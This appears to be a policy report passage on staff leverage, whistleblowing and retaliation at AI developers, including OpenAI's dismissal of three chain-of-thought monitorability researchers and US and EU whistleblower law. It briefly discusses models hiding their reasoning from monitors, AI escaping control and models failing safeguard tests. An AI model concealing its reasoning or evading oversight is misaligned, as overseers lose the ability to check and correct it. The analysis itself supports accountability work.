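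Delaying a model can cost much more than any of this except the loss of the whole staff. In the worked example, a three-month wait leaves shareholders $2.4bn worse off. Suppose the developer has 5,000 employees and each resignation costs it $5m in recruitment and delayed work. Staff would then need to credibly threaten 480 resignations, nearly a tenth of the company, to make waiting the cheaper choice. With a strong rival in the market, waiting leaves shareholders $38.4bn worse off, which is more than the $25bn cost of losing all 5,000 employees.

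The $5m figure is a guess, and losses would not rise in proportion to the number of employees who leave. If nearly everyone left, the shareholders might lose the whole $200bn company. Employees can therefore stop an expensive launch if almost all of them object, or if the objectors include the few people needed to run the model. A petition signed by 5% of the staff is unlikely to be enough.

OpenAI's staff could unite in 2023 because they all stood to lose if the company collapsed. A launch, by contrast, divides employees, because those who think a safeguard is weak will often work with others who think it is fine. All of them may also own shares that a successful launch would make more valuable.

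### Campaigns that left no record

Successful campaigns attract more attention than failures, so a list of famous cases makes employees look more powerful than they are. The public knows about DeepMind's two ignored petitions mainly because someone spoke to journalists. In April 2018, while the Maven petition was gathering thousands of names, the Tech Workers Coalition started a broader one asking Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon to avoid Pentagon contracts. It had 199 signatures when *Tech workers revolt*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported on it, and hardly anyone cites it as evidence about employee power.

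Punishment can also end a campaign before it grows. In 2024, Google fired 28 employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. This did not deter everyone. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, from HR NEWS, reports that Sofia Liguori, one of the two researchers who revealed the ban on criticism, learned about Nimbus from the firings. She then spent a year organising colleagues before she resigned, and concluded that they should have gone on strike. But there is no record of the people who decided to keep quiet after the firings.

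Employees also sometimes succeed without the public finding out. An engineer may privately persuade her manager to fix a safeguard, or a chief executive may drop a reckless plan because he knows how the staff would react. Disagreements about a particular release are especially likely to stay private, since employees can't explain their objections in public without revealing confidential test results. The lack of any well-known campaign against a launch is therefore weak evidence that employees never object to launches or delay them.

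A developer could produce better evidence by logging every objection that staff make before a release, who decided on it, and what changed. An outside auditor could publish the totals without the technical details. If managers had rejected all 40 requests for more testing, staff would know that they needed more than a right to complain.

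## Individual warnings, dismissals and whistleblower protection at AI developers

Only a few people at a developer may know that a new model has failed a safety test, too few for a petition or a strike. Any of them can still tell a manager, the board, a regulator, an outside expert or a journalist. What they risk depends on whom they tell, what they signed when they joined and where they work.

### Reasons to keep quiet

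AI developers make their staff sign confidentiality agreements, which usually cover safety test results. A court may refuse to enforce such an agreement against someone who reports a danger to the government. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues point out in their paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) that employees who don't know this, or don't want to risk a court case, will stay silent anyway. Two of the four work for the AI Whistleblower Initiative or have advised on European reporting channels, and all four want stronger protection.

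Money is another reason employees may not speak up. Engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity, according to Gitau and colleagues. An engineer can easily have several times her salary locked up in equity. Many researchers also need their employer to sponsor a visa, so losing the job could mean leaving the country.

The conduct an employee witnesses may be legal. American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes or breaches of regulations. Until 2026, hardly any law required an AI developer to pass its own safety tests, so someone who reported a reckless launch often could not cite a violation.

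### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed that OpenAI had been requiring departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and never to tell anyone about the promise. Those who refused could lose their vested equity.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had resigned that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company later. He said the equity was about 85% of his family's wealth.

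Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause allowing it to do so, and that he was embarrassed by the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take the equity back. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity and released most former employees from the ban on criticizing the company.

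If Altman was right that OpenAI had never used the clause, a company can silence former employees with the threat alone. People who stood to lose millions had a strong reason to sign, and outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who said nothing had promised to stay silent.

### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The four still at OpenAI withheld their names. The signatories argued that existing whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

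They made four requests:

| Request | What developers have done |
|---|---|
| Don't ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity | OpenAI dropped its exit terms in 2024. Google said only in October 2026 that it would not enforce a lifelong ban on criticism |
| Give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI and Anthropic set up anonymous internal channels, and California now requires large developers to have one. These channels mainly reach the company's own leaders |
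| Let staff raise concerns openly, provided they protect trade secrets | Hundreds of employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026, but staff who deal with outside experts face unclear limits |
| Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | No frontier developer is known to have agreed |

Developers have done the most to meet the first request, which was easy to grant once the exit agreements had become a scandal. The fourth would require them to give up control over their secrets, but it is the only one that would help an employee whose company, board and regulator had all ignored her.

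### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had worked on keeping AI models' reasoning readable. Many models write out their steps, called a chain of thought, before answering, and staff can read these steps to check what a model is doing. OpenAI's investigators did this after the break-in at Hugging Face. The three researchers worried that new designs would let models do more reasoning without writing it down.

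*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes the months before the dismissals. By August, Balesni and others had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was investigating the break-in. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

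On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the article "confused", and the company began looking for a leaker. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired all three in separate meetings at 2 p.m.

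Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They called the freedom to work with outside experts "an essential safety mechanism", arguing that safety staff see new risks first but need outsiders' help to work out what to do about them. They asked OpenAI to go ahead with its plan to embed outside auditors, stop developing models in ways that make them harder to monitor, and write down how staff may work with outside groups.

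Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints the response OpenAI published the next day. In it, OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It denied firing them, or anyone else, for raising concerns.

| Disputed point | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
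|---|---|---|
| Why OpenAI fired them | Korbak was told it was how he communicated with METR, and Balesni that he talked too much to outside safety groups. Neither got a written reason | They mishandled sensitive information |
| Use of Signal | Disappearing messages are normal security practice | Signal was not an approved channel, but this was not the only reason |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | She had asked for its removal. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not a problem |
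| Confidential information | They never gave any to outsiders | It has not said publicly what they mishandled |

Greenblatt also denies leaking anything to The Information. Balesni says OpenAI's investigators named him as the suspect.

Korbak believes that OpenAI fired him for his warnings about monitoring, as he wrote in a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether he is right, because OpenAI has published no evidence and the researchers have an interest in how people see them. Both sides could be partly right. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and her managers may enforce the rule more eagerly because she has been a nuisance. A fair test would be whether OpenAI has fired people for using Signal in the same way to discuss something uncontroversial. The Safety and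 Security Committee, which can halt a release and needs honest reports to do so, could ask an outside lawyer to check.

OpenAI has a good reason not to discuss individual employees, but it could publish the rule they broke without saying who did what. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. This is second-hand, but it's what one would expect if staff don't know which conversations are allowed.

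The researchers' fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to shut out METR has so far proved too pessimistic. Later in October OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, so outsiders got less than the researchers had hoped for.

In April 2024 OpenAI had already fired two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. OpenAI then had more than two years to clarify what counts as ordinary consultation, but the company and the researcher disagreed about this again in the later case, though the two episodes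 may have nothing else in common.

### What testimony can establish

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in early September 2026. He said he did not want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI, and warned that such systems could escape control and threaten humanity, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in had shocked him a few days earlier. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested.

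Coxon gave up money, so he probably meant what he said, which matters because so many people in the industry profit from talking up its power. His sincerity doesn't show that he was right. Researchers with much the same information stayed at Anthropic, and they may have been less worried, more hopeful about changing the company from within, or less willing to lose their shares.

Insiders are much more reliable about events they have witnessed than about the future. When Jan Leike resigned in 2024 as joint head of OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI, he complained that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its total. Anyone with access to the company's records could check his claim, which bears directly on whether OpenAI kept a safety commitment. A researcher's estimate of the chance of human extinction may be well informed, but it is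 an opinion about something the researcher can't have observed.

The number of public warnings is also a poor measure of how many employees are worried. If ten of a developer's 5,000 employees speak out against a launch, it could be that 100 think the launch is reckless and a tenth of them say so, or that 1,000 think so and only one in a hundred of them dares to.

People who speak out tend to be more worried than their colleagues, easier to re-employ and better able to do without their equity, and few are likely to depend on a visa. Journalists and campaigners then choose the most striking among them. Interviews such as those collected by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, are skewed in the same way unless the interviewer contacts a random sample of staff and most of them respond. An anonymous staff survey run by someone outside the company would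 be better evidence.

### The law at the end of 2026

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August. Congress has not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025.

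| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another such employee with power to investigate | A lawsuit, a temporary court order against the employer, and legal fees |
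| EU directive and AI Act | Current and former workers, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and suppliers' staff | A breach of the AI Act | The company, a national authority or the EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public | Compensation and temporary protection under national law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A breach of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | The Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague with power to act | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |

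SB 53 sets much the same threshold for a catastrophe as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn of damage. SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow because it depends on a person's job. It does not cover contractors or an engineer on the payments team who happens to see a failed test, though California's older whistleblower law would protect the engineer if she reported a breach of the law.

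European law protects far more people, and lets them go public if the authorities don't act in time or the danger is imminent. But it covers reports of breaches of the AI Act, not reports of every danger. British law, which covers Google DeepMind's staff in London, protects workers who report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law.

The American bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would also protect people who report some lawful dangers. An employee would need only a reasonable belief that the problem exists, and no contract could take away her rights. Gitau and colleagues want to remove the bill's words about a failure to "appropriately respond". Those words might require an employee to prove both that the danger exists and that the company's response was weak, and the company could defend itself by pointing to almost anything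 it had done.

They also worry that whistleblower protection may not cover outside testers. Many work for organisations that examine a model under an unpaid partnership, so they are neither employees nor contractors of the developer. A similar gap weakened the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for people who report corporate fraud. Officials dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary of the listed company.

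The bill provides double back pay but doesn't mention equity, and courts disagree about whether back pay includes unvested shares. Suppose the engineer from the worked example earns $280,000 a year in cash, has $2m of unvested equity and wins her case a year after being fired. If only cash counts, she gets $560,000, about 28% of the equity she lost. She could get the rest only by returning to the company and staying until her equity vested. Without legal protection, she would be better off staying silent if her chance of being fired was above 12%. If she expected to recover half of the $2m on average, that threshold would rise to 24%.

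The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to pass his bill without a formal vote. The bill was still pending in November. It offers no reward for reporting.

Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could displace part of California's law. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced it in July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would create one national standard for transparency, audits and incident reports. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's staff also said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois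 would be "federalized".

It isn't clear whether federal law would cancel SB 53's ban on retaliation, since a judge might not consider the ban an obligation about catastrophic risk. But half of the protection is for people who report breaches of SB 53 itself, and if federal law cancelled SB 53's duties, employees would have nothing left to report under that half. The damage would be smaller if Congress also passed Grassley's bill, because employees could then report breaches of the new federal duties instead. The discussion draft that became the FRONTIER Act did include whistleblower protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

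Trahan has since been rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, when every bill that has not passed expires and must be reintroduced.

### A failed test ten days before a launch

In an invented case, a tester in San Francisco who works for a large developer checks whether a new model will help people attack power grids. The developer's published safety framework requires the model to refuse, but the model fails her test. Her manager lowers the pass mark and keeps the launch date, which is ten days away.

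SB 53 protects her if she tells California's attorney general, because assessing such risks is her job. She has two grounds. The developer seems to be breaking its own published framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow, and a long power cut could kill more than 50 people. She needs reasonable cause for her belief, not proof. If the test had been about small-scale fraud and the framework didn't mention it, SB 53 would probably not protect her.

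It wouldn't protect her if she told a journalist or messaged an outside expert on Signal for a second opinion. Before reporting, she could use a service run by the AI Whistleblower Initiative that lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information.

Her report might not stop the launch. SB 53 allows the attorney general to seek a penalty of up to $1m per violation but doesn't give the state an explicit power to block a release. A single penalty would be tiny compared with the $4bn cost of waiting in the worked example. She would probably do more good by telling a director, or a board committee that can halt the launch. SB 53 may protect that too, but its wording on internal reports fits managers and fellow safety staff better than it fits directors.

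An AI developer's employee in Paris could go to the EU's AI Office, which can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a dangerous model in Europe. She could also publish her concerns if she reasonably believed the danger was imminent. An employee in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report too, but she can't count on European law to protect her job.

The proposed American bill would protect the employee from retaliation for telling Congress, a regulator or her manager. If the developer fired her, she could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and go to court if the Secretary had not ruled after 180 days. By then the model would have been on sale for nearly six months. The developer would argue that it had responded appropriately by reviewing the pass mark.

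If she did the same work for an outside organisation in San Francisco that tests the model without payment, neither SB 53 nor the American bill would clearly protect her from the developer, even though she had seen the same result.

### Security and candid debate

Developers have serious reasons to resist broad disclosure rights. Their designs are valuable to rivals and foreign governments. Police recently arrested a man on suspicion of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal. Even a truthful report of a failed test could show criminals how to make the model help them. Engineers who expect their doubts to reach the press may also stop writing them down, and the board would then learn less.

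The fired researchers themselves say that a leak can harm safety. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the article in The Information undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to designs that hide a model's reasoning.

These are good reasons to restrict what people disclose and to whom, but weak reasons to let a company punish someone for reporting confidentially to a regulator. The tester in San Francisco can tell the attorney general that the model failed, what the test was for and when the launch is, without handing over the model or the prompts that defeated its safeguards. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure only if other channels had failed or looked futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious, and they would never protect disclosure of classified information. Employees are also less candid when colleagues leave and nobody will explain why.

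Safety concerns are harder to separate from company secrets when the danger lies in a model's design. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, but that it excludes "model architectures" because of the risk of leaks. Whether a model can hide its reasoning depends partly on its architecture, so this exclusion covers some of what most worried the researchers at OpenAI. A developer could work around this by letting METR measure how often a monitor catches the model misbehaving, without explaining how the model works.

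A regulator would need secure systems and staff who understand the tests. Without them, a developer's lawyers could reasonably object to sending it sensitive information, and the tester could find that nobody there was ready to act on her report, as engineers might have found if they had gone to the FAA about Boeing.
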